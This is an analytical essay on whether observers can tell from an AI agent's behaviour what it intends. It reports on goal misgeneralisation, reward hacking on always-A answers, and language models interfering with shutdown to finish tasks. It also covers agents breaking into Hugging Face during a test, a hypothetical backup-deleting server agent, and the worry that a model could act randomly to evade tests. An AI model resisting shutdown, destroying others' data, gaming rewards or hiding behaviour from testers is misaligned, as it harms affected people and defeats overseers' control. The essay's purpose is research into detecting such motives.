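In the best-known experiment on this problem, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*) trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall.

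The agents trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels and learned to reach the coin reliably. An observer would have seen them get past different obstacles in each level and end up at the coin, which looks very much like pursuing the coin adaptively.

The researchers then placed the coin at random spots that the agent could reach. The agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles well. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, which means that in a new setting an agent keeps its abilities but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. In the training levels, getting the coin and getting to the right earned the same points, so the score could not favour either goal.

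They also made the wall permeable to test whether the agent was heading for it. All 114 times that the agent reached the wall, it kept going right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the experiment to illustrate goal misgeneralisation and describes the agent as going to the coin's original location. An ordinary wall stopped the agent there, but the permeable wall test suggests that it was just going right.

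An agent that just moves right can still collect many coins. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude program that only moved right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done 3.63 percentage points better because it was better at avoiding monsters and getting unstuck. When Armstrong and colleagues watched the agent play, they saw it jumping endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

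Their agent, trained with their own proprietary method, got the moved coin in 71.70% of levels. If a real coin-seeker succeeds about that often, seeing an unknown agent collect one moved coin would raise the estimated probability that it was seeking the coin from 30% to only 36%. A tester who checks only whether the outcome recurred is in much the same position as the administrator with his 7/9.

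Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, which estimated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would hit it. Their agent hit the coin more often than this, even when the coin was at the end of every training level. The coin may therefore have attracted the agent a little, though not enough to make it turn back reliably.

Whether "go right" is a goal or a habit is also debatable. Langosco and colleagues propose deciding such questions by comparing the probability that a policy pursuing some goal would produce the observed path with the probability that a fixed set of responses would. They tried this on paths they had constructed in a small grid. The method gave a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to paths that kept leading to the goal's old location, and 0.07 to paths that mostly wandered at random. But the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments,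 and they did not carry it out for CoinRun.

### How much variety does training need?

Varying the coin's position during training can teach an agent to follow the coin. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent missed it far less often, and more variation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. In a maze where a mouse looks for cheese, Langosco and colleagues had to vary the cheese's position over a fairly large area before the agent stopped using position as a guide.

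*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a little variety in training may not be enough. Suppose an agent can earn a reward between 0 and 1 in each level, and going for the wrong target reduces its reward in only 1% of training levels. An agent that always goes for the wrong target can do perfectly in the other 99%, so its average reward is at most 0.01 below the best possible. Training rarely finds the best policy, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best, it may settle on this one. The agent could then fail almost everywhere in use if most real situations are like the rare 1%. The paper's theorem shows that this can happen, but not how often.

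In two environments from one set of experiments, agents given ordinary training pursued the wrong target until about 10% of levels penalised it. In a third environment, the threshold was about 1%. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a safe rule for other tasks.

The same could happen on the server. Suppose the agent's developer deducts points for losing data that somebody needs, but only one training disk in a hundred holds any such data. An agent that always deletes the largest folder would still get at least 99% of the possible score. The developer might think the penalty had taught the agent to protect backups, when it had never learned to check whether anyone needed them. On a server full of important backups, the agent would destroy them repeatedly, and the harm would be incidental each time.

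Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose having a second program look for the levels where the agent's regret (its shortfall from the best achievable score) is greatest, and train the agent more on those. They prove that if this training came close to its ideal, the agent would do nearly as well as possible on any mix of the available levels. In the maze where the cheese was usually in one corner, every version of the method they tried worked when 1% of levels had the cheese elsewhere, but ordinary training did not.

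The practical versions of the method failed when revealing levels were too rare to find. One version also did worse than ordinary training on a task with keys and chests, because its estimate of the best achievable score was wrong. The method also needs a score that is correct in the revealing cases. If the developer's score did not penalize lost backups, searching for such cases would not teach the agent to protect backups.

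### When the rewarded answer is always A

A language model can also learn to choose answers by their position, and then appear to prefer something harmful. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained models on 1,266 four-option school maths problems in which the correct answer was always option A. The reward was accurate for every problem, but a model could earn it either by doing the maths or by always choosing A.

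On new problems with the answers shuffled, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time and got about 26% right. A version trained on shuffled answers got about 67% right. Some larger models did not rely on the shortcut and stayed accurate.

The researchers then asked for help choosing between two careers, earning money by killing people (option A) or through honest work (option B). The small model chose killing in 84% of 50 samples, while the untrained version and the version trained on shuffled answers each chose it in 4%. But when the researchers swapped the two options, the small model never chose killing, so the 84% figure does not show that the training had made it favour violence.

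This result is much cleaner than a recurrence on the server, because the swap changed only the position of the options, not their wording. But it comes from one prompt, and the effect was largely confined to one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, which chose the harmful option A in 26% of samples. Most larger models almost never did. The effect was also hard to remove, and after 200 further training steps with shuffled answers, the small model still chose killing 70% of the time when it was option A.

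Mishra and colleagues treat this as goal misgeneralisation, though "always answer A" could equally be a learned habit. Either way, the option's content did not affect the choice. The models' written reasoning on the maths problems is consistent with this. Qwen2.5-3B sometimes worked out the right number and then chose A anyway. A second model acting as judge found such mismatches in about 66% of Qwen's answers, and a stricter check of the numbers found them in 19%. The training had rewarded only the chosen letter and the format, not whether the choice agreed with the working.

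### When a by-product or a means becomes a target

A harm that started as a by-product of reward may become a goal. An agent may come to value something because it came with reward, and then pursue it even when doing so earns no reward.

Langosco and colleagues saw something like this in the task with keys and chests. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Arghal and colleagues found a similar-looking attraction to useless keys in a language model, but in the keys and chests task the researchers knew that training had made keys valuable.

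On the server, an agent might learn to destroy other teams' backups because this gets its own jobs done sooner, and might keep doing it when it has the machine to itself. A tester would find that the agent no longer gained anything from the loss, and might rule out reward as an explanation, even though reward in training had produced the behaviour. If the agent also found new ways to cause the loss, we could fairly say that it now sought the loss for its own sake.

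*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) examines how such preferences form. The researchers trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes. Twelve agents had a single goal, such as a red cross, and the other 96 had one goal and then another. The researchers then put two objects in a maze, often ones the agent had never seen, and recorded which it reached first, repeating this 100 times for each of 276 pairs.

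The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young used some of the pairs to give each object a single score for each agent. These scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Agents tended to prefer objects that resembled their training goal, especially in shape. After being trained again with a new goal, they still valued features of the first goal, even those the new one lacked.

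If larger systems behave similarly, retraining an agent on harmless tasks may not remove an attraction it picked up earlier. Whether they do is quite uncertain, because these agents were small and saw only simple images. The colours and shapes were also part of the rewarded object, whereas the other team's loss happens elsewhere. The server agent may never observe that loss, which would make it less likely to learn to value it.

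### Do models resist shutdown in order to survive?

The most prominent dispute about means and ends concerns models that resist being switched off. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) of the research group Palisade report more than 100,000 trials with thirteen language models. They gave each model a simple task, such as a set of maths problems, and told it partway through that its computer would shut down. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown so that they could finish. Some did so in up to 97% of trials even when explicitly told not to.

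A model that valued its own survival might behave like this. So might a model that wanted to finish the problems and could not do so with the computer off. A team at Google DeepMind tried to separate the two explanations in its own version of the test, using Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| What the model knew | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about a shutdown until the notice arrived | 7% |
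| A shutdown might come, and it must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown took priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model would replace it | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. The team counted any other response as a failure to comply, including harmless ones such as handing in the answers early, so the first row does not mean that the model interfered in 93% of runs. When the instructions gave shutdown clear priority, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also made no attempt to avoid it in 500 samples. When the shutdown came only after the model had finished the problems, all three models complied every time.

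A model with a strong wish to stay on should also have resisted shutdown after finishing its task. Gemini had already shown that it could interfere, so inability is a poor explanation for the lack of resistance here. The team concluded that conflicting instructions explained the behaviour without any drive to survive, but it did not rule out a mild preference for staying on. A thousand runs without resistance are also compatible with a true resistance rate of up to about 0.3%.

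Clear instructions did not work for every model Palisade tested. OpenAI's codex-mini prevented the shutdown 47% of the time in the earlier tests, although the instructions told it to allow shutdown even if the task was incomplete. Schlatter and colleagues found that the strength and clarity of the instruction affected whether models obeyed it. Models were also less likely to obey it in the system prompt, where a developer puts standing instructions, than in the user's message. When the DeepMind team tried Palisade's clarified instructions, they worked less well than the team's own.

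The two sets of results are compatible, since one wording removed the resistance in three models while other wordings left it in place in some models. The evidence on survival is more mixed. Palisade saw more resistance when it told models they would never run again, but the DeepMind team saw none when it combined a similar threat with a clear order of priorities. Palisade thought the models probably recognised its scenario as fiction. Gemini's reasoning also often raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

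Even if the DeepMind team is right about the motive, the interference was not incidental. A model that stops a shutdown in order to finish its maths problems chooses that action because it keeps the computer running, which is a means to finishing them. The model therefore intended to prevent the shutdown. The team described the danger as one of accidents, in which neither the user nor the model intends harm, but that description may be true only of any further damage.

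The team's experiments are therefore better evidence about the purpose of staying on than about whether the models tried to stay on. If the models resisted only to complete the task, making the priorities clear should remove the resistance, and in Gemini it did.

It can be hard to tell from the outside what purpose a harmful act served. After OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a hacking test in July 2026, the presumed motive was to steal the answers. But outside investigators who read the agents' reasoning concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's scorer worked (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

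People who agree that shutdown resistance is a means to an end still disagree about how reassuring that is. The less worried point out that an operator who can set a model's goals in plain language can also set limits that override them, as the DeepMind team did. Others reply that staying on helps with almost any task, as do many other unwanted behaviors, and that nobody can list them all in a prompt. The disagreement depends partly on whether a model's goals come mostly from its current instructions or persist from one task to the next. Brown and Young's agents kept some of their old preferences after retraining, but they took no instructions, so the result cannot show whether a language model would set such preferences aside when told to.

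## Can behaviour alone ever settle the question?

Every test so far has failed to rule out some rival explanation. Better tests might rule out the rest, or there might be a limit to what anyone can learn about an agent's aims by watching it. Which is true depends on what the observer assumes about how well the agent plans. If the agent always does what it believes best serves its goals, its reactions to the right changes in its circumstances show what it intends. Without any assumption about its planning, its behaviour is consistent with any goal.

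### Guaranteeing the harm

Most of the tests on the server obstructed the harm or undid it. Ward and colleagues instead ask what the agent would do if the harm were certain to happen anyway. By their definition, an agent intended to cause an outcome with an action if some other action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause that outcome too. So when Bob burned down his garage, he intended to collect the insurance but not to destroy Alice's car.

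A *guaranteed-outcome test* makes an outcome certain in advance and checks whether the system still takes the action that would have caused it. On the server, the administrator could tell the agent that the other team has lost the only key to its encrypted backups. The data would then be lost whatever the agent did, but the files would still take up 300 gigabytes. An agent that wanted the space would still have a reason to delete them, but one that wanted the data lost would not.

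What the agent does next also depends on its other reasons. Suppose three agents each deleted the backups when they could have cleared old caches instead. Free space is worth 10 to all of them, and the loss is worth 5 to the two that want it. The route an agent finds easier costs it 1 in effort, and the other costs it 3. (The numbers are invented.)

| Agent | Value of deleting the backups | Value of clearing the caches | Value of clearing the caches once the loss is certain | What it does in the test |
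|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the loss, finds the caches easier | 12 | 9 | 14 | Switches to the caches |
| Wants only space, finds the backups easier | 9 | 7 | 7 | Deletes the backups |
| Wants the loss, finds the backups easier | 14 | 7 | 12 | Deletes the backups |

The agent in the last row wants the loss but doesn't switch, because deleting the backups is also less work. Once the loss is certain, the agent behaves just like one that never cared about it. The test therefore shows whether the loss made a difference to the agent's choice, but doesn't establish whether the agent wanted the loss.

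Ward and colleagues refine their definition for cases where an agent has several reasons to act. Their example is a donor who wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction, but would not donate for only one of these reasons. A set of outcomes counts as intended if guaranteeing all of them would make the alternative just as good, but guaranteeing only some of them would not. If the administrator guaranteed both the loss and the saved effort, clearing the caches would be worth 14 to the agent in the last row, the same as deleting the backups. Guaranteeing only one would not be enough. The definition therefore counts the loss as intended, although a test that guaranteed only the loss would not detect this.

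Checking every combination of outcomes is rarely feasible. When Ward and colleagues apply their test to the CoinRun agent that ignored the moved coin, they conclude only that the coin was not a sufficient reason on its own.

The definition also depends on what the agent believes. In a well-known philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian, because he did not know the pedestrian was his uncle.

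### When is a change of behaviour enough?

An administrator cannot read the values in the table from a log. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a second definition that uses only behaviour, so the observer doesn't need to know what the agent values or believes. The observer records the agent's policy, guarantees an outcome, and records the policy again. If the policy changes, the outcome counts as intended. As in the first definition, the observer uses the smallest set of outcomes that produces a change.

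Their Theorem 14 proves that the two definitions agree if the agent meets two conditions:

1. It acts optimally under every intervention, meaning that it gets as much expected *utility* (value by its own standards) as it can, whatever the observer changes.
2. It chooses one policy over another only if that policy gives it strictly higher utility.

Suppose an optimal agent stops deleting the backups once the loss is certain. Deleting them would still be worth exactly as much as before, because it would have caused the loss anyway. An optimal agent would therefore stop only if the alternative had become at least as good, which is what the original definition of intention requires.

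Suppose the agent did seek the loss. Guaranteeing the loss makes some alternative at least as good as deleting the backups. If the alternative is better, an optimal agent must switch to it. If the two are equally good, an optimal agent could choose either, but the second condition breaks the tie in favour of switching.

Real agents do not meet either condition. The agent that wants the loss and finds the caches easier might skip the message about the lost key. It would then go on deleting backups for a value of 12 when it could have had 14. Because this choice is not optimal, the agent would fail the behavioural test for intention even though it sought the loss. The failures of memory, planning and attention described earlier can all hide pursuit in this way.

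An agent that changes course for no gain can cause the opposite error. Suppose an agent wants only space, finds both routes equally easy, and picks one at random each time the prompt changes. It never intended the loss, since clearing the caches was just as good from the start. But if it happens to switch after hearing about the lost key, the behavioural test counts the loss as intended. The second condition excludes such agents. In their introduction, Ward and colleagues describe it more loosely as requiring that an agent "only adapts its behaviour to gain utility".

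Breaking either condition can also lead to the opposite error. An agent that reacts to a reworded prompt by choosing something worse is not acting optimally, and it too will seem to have intended the harm. An agent that sought the loss but keeps to its old plan when the options are tied breaks the second condition and will seem not to have intended the loss.

Wording often affects how language models respond. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports an experiment on 240 unfinished passages of a model's reasoning about its next move on a grid. Adding a neutral sentence that named no action changed the model's preferred move in 9.6% of them. The researchers chose equal numbers of passages from each of six confidence levels, so the rate in ordinary use could be quite different.

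Suppose, though, that 9.6% of indifferent server agents changed course after any added sentence, and that 86% of agents that sought the loss changed course when the loss was guaranteed. A change of course would then raise the administrator's estimate that an agent sought the loss from 30% to 79%. If only 2% of indifferent agents changed course, the estimate would rise to 95%.

### The translation that GPT-4 refused

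Ward and colleagues tried the behavioural test on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. In one conversation, a user thinks he is having a heart attack and asks whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 tells him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. If he adds that an ambulance is already on its way, GPT-4 recommends the aspirin. According to the test, GPT-4 intended him to get medical help.

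The test also identified means. The researchers told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana" and informed it that the user would do so only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 hinted at a fruit that monkeys like, and once the user said "monkey", it moved on to "banana". In a simpler version without the monkey, GPT-4 stopped trying to elicit the word when the user said "banana" unprompted, but kept trying when the user said "apple".

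A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, and it did. In a second version of the request, the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, and GPT-4 refused. Because GPT-4's behaviour changed when the user was guaranteed to have the knowledge, the definition, applied naively, wrongly implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach him to make an explosive.

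Ward and colleagues offer two readings of GPT-4's behaviour. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named C-4, in which case it resembles Louis and did not intend to teach anyone to make explosives. Or it may have known all along, and the mention of C-4 shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. On that reading, they say, teaching the user may have been intentional.

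Even on the second reading, the refusal is poor evidence of that intention, because GPT-4 may have been reacting to the mention of the explosive rather than to the fact that the user already had the knowledge. A learned habit of refusing prompts that mention explosives would produce the same result. The added sentence both made the outcome certain and named the explosive, so the test cannot separate their effects.

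These conversations are demonstrations without measured rates, and GPT-4 is far behind current models. A newer model might well recognise the instructions the first time. But the flaw is in the test, and it could appear with any model that responds to more than one feature of a sentence.

### Any goal fits any behaviour

Theorem 14 assumes an agent that plans perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without knowing how well the agent plans. They were interested in machines that learn what people want by watching them, but their main theorem does not require the agent to be human.

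They split an agent into a *planner* and a goal. They call the goal a reward function, meaning what the agent wants rather than a score used in training. The planner, which contains all of the agent's skills, mistakes and biases, turns the goal into a policy. Observers see only the policy. The theorem is that for any policy and any goal, some planner turns that goal into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores its goal and always produces that policy is enough.

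Suppose the server agent deletes the backup folder and leaves the second copy alone. At least four descriptions fit:

| Planner | Goal | Why it leaves the second copy alone |
|---|---|---|
| Poor: never checks whether a deletion was final | Make the other team lose its data | Thinks the data is already gone |
| Good | Free 200 gigabytes | Deleting the copy would free no space on the full disk |
| Fixed response: deletes any ".bak" file it sees | None | Never saw the copy |
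| Perverse: picks the worst action it can think of for its goal | Keep the other team's data safe | Thinks it has already done its worst |

Further tests can rule out particular descriptions of the agent. If the administrator puts the backups on an otherwise empty disk and the agent leaves them alone, the fixed response is wrong, and so is the poor planner as described. But a slightly different poor planner would still fit, one that wants the loss just as much and never found the backups because it looks through folders only when it needs space. The theorem guarantees that the administrator can always find another such planner that fits the agent's behaviour, even if he knows what the agent would do in every possible situation.

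An operator might not care which description is right if they all predict the same behaviour. But their predictions will differ if the developer replaces the model with one that has the same goal and plans better. An agent that wants the loss will now find the second copy and delete it, while an agent that wants space will just free up space faster.

### Does simplicity help?

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simpler explanations cannot rule out the perverse planner. Scientists usually rely on that preference when they have too many explanations, and most people would reject the perverse planner on those grounds. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

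A program that contains a planner and a goal needs only a little more code to produce the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. It also takes only a little code to turn the policy into a pair that explains nothing. One such pair is a planner that ignores any goal, together with no goal. Another is a planner that always takes the most rewarding action, together with the goal of doing exactly what the policy does. These pairs are therefore always among the simplest.

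Choosing the simplest explanation of the behaviour also doesn't settle whether the agent wants the harm or wants to prevent it. Reversing both the planner and the goal leaves the policy unchanged and adds only a few symbols to the program. An agent that skilfully tries to cause the data loss is therefore about as simple as one that tries to protect the data and always chooses the worst way to do it.

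Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the description people would find reasonable is more complex than the empty ones. Their reasons are that human biases are full of detail, that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple way to infer goals from behaviour.

One good objection is that if the policy really came from a planner with a goal, the shortest program for the policy might contain that planner and goal. The empty pairs contain the policy, so they would be slightly longer. This may well be true of some AI systems, which could have simpler goals and fewer quirks than people. But the difference might be only a few symbols, and which description is shorter could depend on the programming language.

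The administrator's earlier calculations avoided the problem only because they assumed a planner. When he said that a strong agent that wanted the loss would delete the second copy 86% of the time, he was describing how well it plans. As Armstrong and Mindermann point out, the probability of a behaviour given a goal is undefined without probabilities for the possible planners, so Bayes' rule cannot be applied.

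### How far does behaviour predict conduct in new settings?

Even an agent that plans well towards a known goal may be unpredictable in a new setting. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that an agent maximises its expected utility, that observers can see the results it is trying to improve, and that it knows what its actions do in the setting where they watched it. The observers still don't know the agent's full causal model, so they may be unable to predict what it would choose elsewhere.

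Their example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments. In the original setting, 40% of patients do well on the first treatment and 60% on the second. A hospital then wants to use the system for patients who also take another drug, which fixes everyone's blood pressure at a level that only 40% of the original patients had. Two causal models fit all the original data but disagree about the new patients:

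| | Do well on the first treatment | Do well on the second treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients, under either model | 40% | 60% |
| New patients, if the system believes model A | 20% | 80% |
| New patients, if the system believes model B | 80% | 40% |

A system that believes model A is correct will choose the second treatment, and one that believes model B is correct will choose the first, even though their past behaviour is identical.

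The models can disagree because nobody saw how the other 60% of patients respond at the new blood pressure. Among the 40% who already had that blood pressure, everyone did well on the second treatment and half did well on the first. So the system's model could predict that the second treatment will work for anywhere from 40% to 100% of the new patients, and the first for anywhere from 20% to 80%. These ranges overlap, so an observer can't rule out either choice.

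If 90% of the original patients had had that blood pressure and responded in the same proportions, the ranges would be 90% to 100% and 45% to 55%. An observer could then be sure the system would choose the second treatment. Bellot and colleagues prove more generally that an observer can rule out an action in the new setting exactly when the worst the agent could believe about some alternative is better than the best it could believe about that action.

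Watching the agent in several settings narrows the ranges. But if the agent knows that something has changed, and neither it nor the observer knows how, past behaviour rules nothing out. The administrator can therefore say more about a server like the ones he tested than about one with unfamiliar permissions and scripts.

The most awkward assumption for a harm test is that observers can see what the agent is trying to improve, because that is what the test is meant to find out. In an example from Bellot and colleagues that makes this assumption, the original data allow the system's preference for the second treatment to be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1. The range widens to between −0.64 and 0.82 if the system instead pursues its own notion of health and, whenever the measured result is good, there is at least a 90% chance that the system also counts the patient as healthy.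 If observers know nothing about how the system's goal relates to the measured result, the range covers the entire scale.

They also consider whether an AI system *believes* it is doing harm, meaning that it believes a patient would have been better off with a default treatment. Suppose the first treatment is the default for the original patients. The system might believe that the second treatment harms nobody, or that it harms half of the 40% whom the first would have helped. (The other half have the blood pressure at which everyone does well on the second.) Its prescriptions are consistent with both beliefs. The administrator's question, whether the system is seeking harm, is harder because a system can believe it is causing harm without seeking it.

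### What the theorems leave open

People judge one another's goals from conduct every day, and they often agree. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, this means people share assumptions about what humans tend to want and how sensibly they act, which they cannot have learned from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and hope a few will be enough to infer the rest from data.

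Their theorem does not rule out this reply, and Theorem 14 is an extreme case of it that assumes optimality. A weaker assumption may be enough for a harm test. If the agent easily passes the positive control with the dummy file, the administrator could assume that it plans about as well for a harmful goal as for a harmless one. Their theorem still allows for an agent that plans very well with dummy files and very badly with backups. But both tasks use the same commands, so the assumption is reasonable unless the agent has a reason to hide its skill.

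The assumption has to fit the kind of mistakes the agent makes. Researchers who infer goals from behaviour often assume that an agent chooses better actions more often than worse ones and errs at random. Armstrong and Mindermann note that this approach fails when errors are systematic, because a repeated mistake then looks like a preference. An agent that always misreads one error message would be an example.

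Another reply is to intervene more, and in more varied ways. Richens and Everitt proved that enough interventions reveal the causal model of an agent that plans well, and Theorem 14 shows that they also reveal its intentions. Without an assumption about planning, no number of interventions is enough, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem holds even when the observer knows the agent's behaviour in every situation. More tests still help in practice, because anyone defending an unlikely explanation must make it stranger to fit the results, but rejecting an explanation for being strange also requires an assumption.

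The remaining reply is to look inside the system. The theorem concerns only what an observer can infer from a policy, so it does not apply to evidence about how the system produces that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She would make the same decision whether she wanted his money or wanted to flatter him by losing and had concluded from his confident play that he held the one hand that beats hers.

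Suppose Alice runs on a program that anyone can read. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above 50%, she wants the money. If it estimates her chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when that chance is below 50%, she wants to lose to him. But reading the program reveals her goal only if its parts mean what their labels suggest, and a language model's inner workings have no labels.

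Arghal and colleagues looked for evidence inside their grid agent. They decoded a rough map and plans several moves long from its internal activity, and found that as the model reasoned, this activity carried less information about the layout and more about the next move. They conclude that behavioural tests need to be combined with this kind of evidence. In the server case, such evidence might show whether the agent had registered that a second copy existed, which would distinguish an agent that never noticed the copy from one that noticed and didn't care.

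Finding knowledge inside a system does not prove that the system acts on it. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must encode a model of its environment in its policy, but it does not show that the agent uses the model to plan. An agent could likewise represent the other team's loss without choosing any action because of it. To find out, a researcher would have to alter the representation and see whether the agent's choice changed.

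Asking the system what it meant to do is easier but less reliable. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers put a word into a Claude model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually answered, correctly, that it had not. But when the researchers also inserted the concept behind the word into the model's earlier internal activity, it claimed it had said the word on purpose, and sometimes made up a plausible reason. The answers evidently drew on the model's earlier internal states, but the model could still be confidently wrong, and an administrator who had only the transcript would not know which answers to believe.

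## Which test designs tell the explanations apart?

No single test can show the administrator why the agent deleted the backups, but several together might, because each explanation predicts a different set of results. Suppose he is considering four kinds of agent. The first, a capable seeker, wants the other team to lose its data and can usually get past an obstacle. The second, a limited seeker, wants the same thing but usually can't. The third wants only disk space, so the data loss is a by-product. The fourth deletes ".bak" files out of habit.

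He prepares two setups. In one, a second copy of the backups sits on the archive machine behind several obstacles. In the other, no second copy exists, but the full disk also holds a folder of old caches that is as large as the backup folder and as easy to delete. Deleting either folder frees the 200 gigabytes.

| | Positive control: delete a dummy file on the archive machine | Larger budget, with the second copy in place | Harmless route with equal reward: backups or caches | Cue removed: same choice, backups renamed | Outcome guaranteed: same choice, data already lost |
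|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Capable seeker** | Usually succeeds | Deletes the copy, as before | Always deletes the backups | Always deletes the backups | Deletes the backups half the time |
| **Limited seeker** | Usually fails | Deletes the copy more often, if it was short of steps | Always deletes the backups | Always deletes the backups, if it can tell what they are | Deletes the backups half the time, if it understands that the data is lost |
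| **By-product** | Depends on its skill | Leaves the copy alone | Deletes the backups half the time | Deletes the backups half the time | Deletes the backups half the time |
| **Habit** | Depends on its skill | Leaves the copy alone, unless it comes across a ".bak" file | Always deletes the backups | Deletes the backups half the time | Always deletes the backups |

The positive control measures only what the agent can do, which determines how informative a null result with the second copy is. A larger step budget should help an agent that seeks the harm but was running out of steps. It should make no difference to an agent whose only goal is to free space, since it stops once it has freed 200 gigabytes.

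The last three tests work best as a set. When the two folders are equally easy to delete, even a slight wish for the loss should lead to choosing the backups. Renaming the files removes the trigger for the habit, but a seeker that knows which files are the backups should still choose them. If the administrator announces that the only decryption key is gone, a seeker no longer has a reason to prefer the backups, but the habit continues.

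In 20 runs of each of the three versions, a capable seeker would delete the backups about 20, 20 and 10 times, respectively. The agent with the habit would delete them about 20, 10 and 20 times, and the agent that wants only space would delete them about 10 times in each version. An agent that picks at random in every run has about a one-in-a-million chance of picking the backups in all 20 runs of a version.

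A limited seeker may not fit this pattern. If it recognises backups only by the ending ".bak" and doesn't read the message about the key, it will delete them 20, 10 and 20 times, like the agent with the habit. The administrator can check for these limits in separate runs by asking the agent what the renamed folder holds and whether the other team can still recover its data.

### How each test can mislead

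With a larger step budget, an agent may delete more files out of habit. An agent with 200 steps may list more folders than one with 50, find the second copy and delete it on sight. An agent that knows it has many steps left may also decide that its job includes a general tidy-up. The administrator can put an unrelated ".bak" file where the agent will find it. If the agent deletes that file too, the extra deletions don't point to an interest in the other team's data.

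The harmless route has to seem equally good to the agent, not just to the tester. An agent that wants only space might avoid the caches because it thinks a running program needs them, which would make it look like a seeker. It might also always delete the first folder listed, much as the small model trained on maths problems learned to choose option A. Swapping the folder order in half the runs would reveal that habit.

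Making the caches slightly easier to delete sharpens the test, because an agent that wants only space should then always choose them. But an agent that seeks the loss will also choose them if it values the loss less than the effort saved.

Renaming the files may not remove the cue that triggers the habit, which could be the folder's size or age. It may also hide the backups from an agent that wants to destroy them. A note explaining what the folder holds would let such an agent identify them, but the word "backup" in the note could trigger the habit again.

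The announcement about the key may do more than guarantee the outcome, a problem Ward and colleagues also met when GPT-4 refused to translate the explosives recipe. The administrator therefore needs a matching control message, for instance that the team has moved the key to a safe. An agent that changes course after both messages is reacting to something other than the loss.

In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Aditya and Gerson investigated several worrying actions by language models and found that careful changes to the prompt or environment were by far their most effective way to check a suspected motive. They caution that it is hard to know what such a change actually affects.

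One of their cases also shows why real results may not match any row of the table. They asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors. The company's documents included a legal review showing that its main client was using the product for mass surveillance in Myanmar. The model added a warning to the email in 65% of runs, but in none of the runs where the researchers replaced the review with mundane content.

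Removing the ethical content from the review lowered the rate to 35%. Other single changes, such as removing the legal concerns, lowered it by about 10 percentage points or less. The rate fell to about 3% only when the researchers removed several motives together. The model also treated recipients differently, adding a warning to 88% of emails to the company's board but only 23% of those to a regulator and 11% of those to landlords. A model moved by ethics alone should have warned these recipients at more similar rates.

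Ethical concern was the largest single influence on the model, but far from the only one. A server agent could likewise have a habit of deleting ".bak" files and mildly want the backups lost. It might delete them in 20, 15 and 17 of the 20 runs, and the administrator should then report a mixture rather than force the result into the nearest row.

Aditya and Gerson also compared runs in which the model wrote that it might be in a test with runs in which it did not, and found nearly identical behaviour. That check takes very little effort and would be useful on the server, where a capable seeker that recognised the test could pick folders at random to look harmless. But it can't detect a model that recognises a test without writing that it does.

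### Fifty runs without an adaptation

Suppose the agent gets around the obstacles and deletes the dummy file in 12% of control runs, but doesn't delete the second copy in any of 50 runs. If it was trying equally hard in both cases, and the runs were independent, the probability of 50 failures would be 0.88⁵⁰, or about 0.2%. A single null result from an agent this weak lowered the administrator's estimate only from 30% to 28%. On these assumptions, 50 null results lower it to less than 0.1%.

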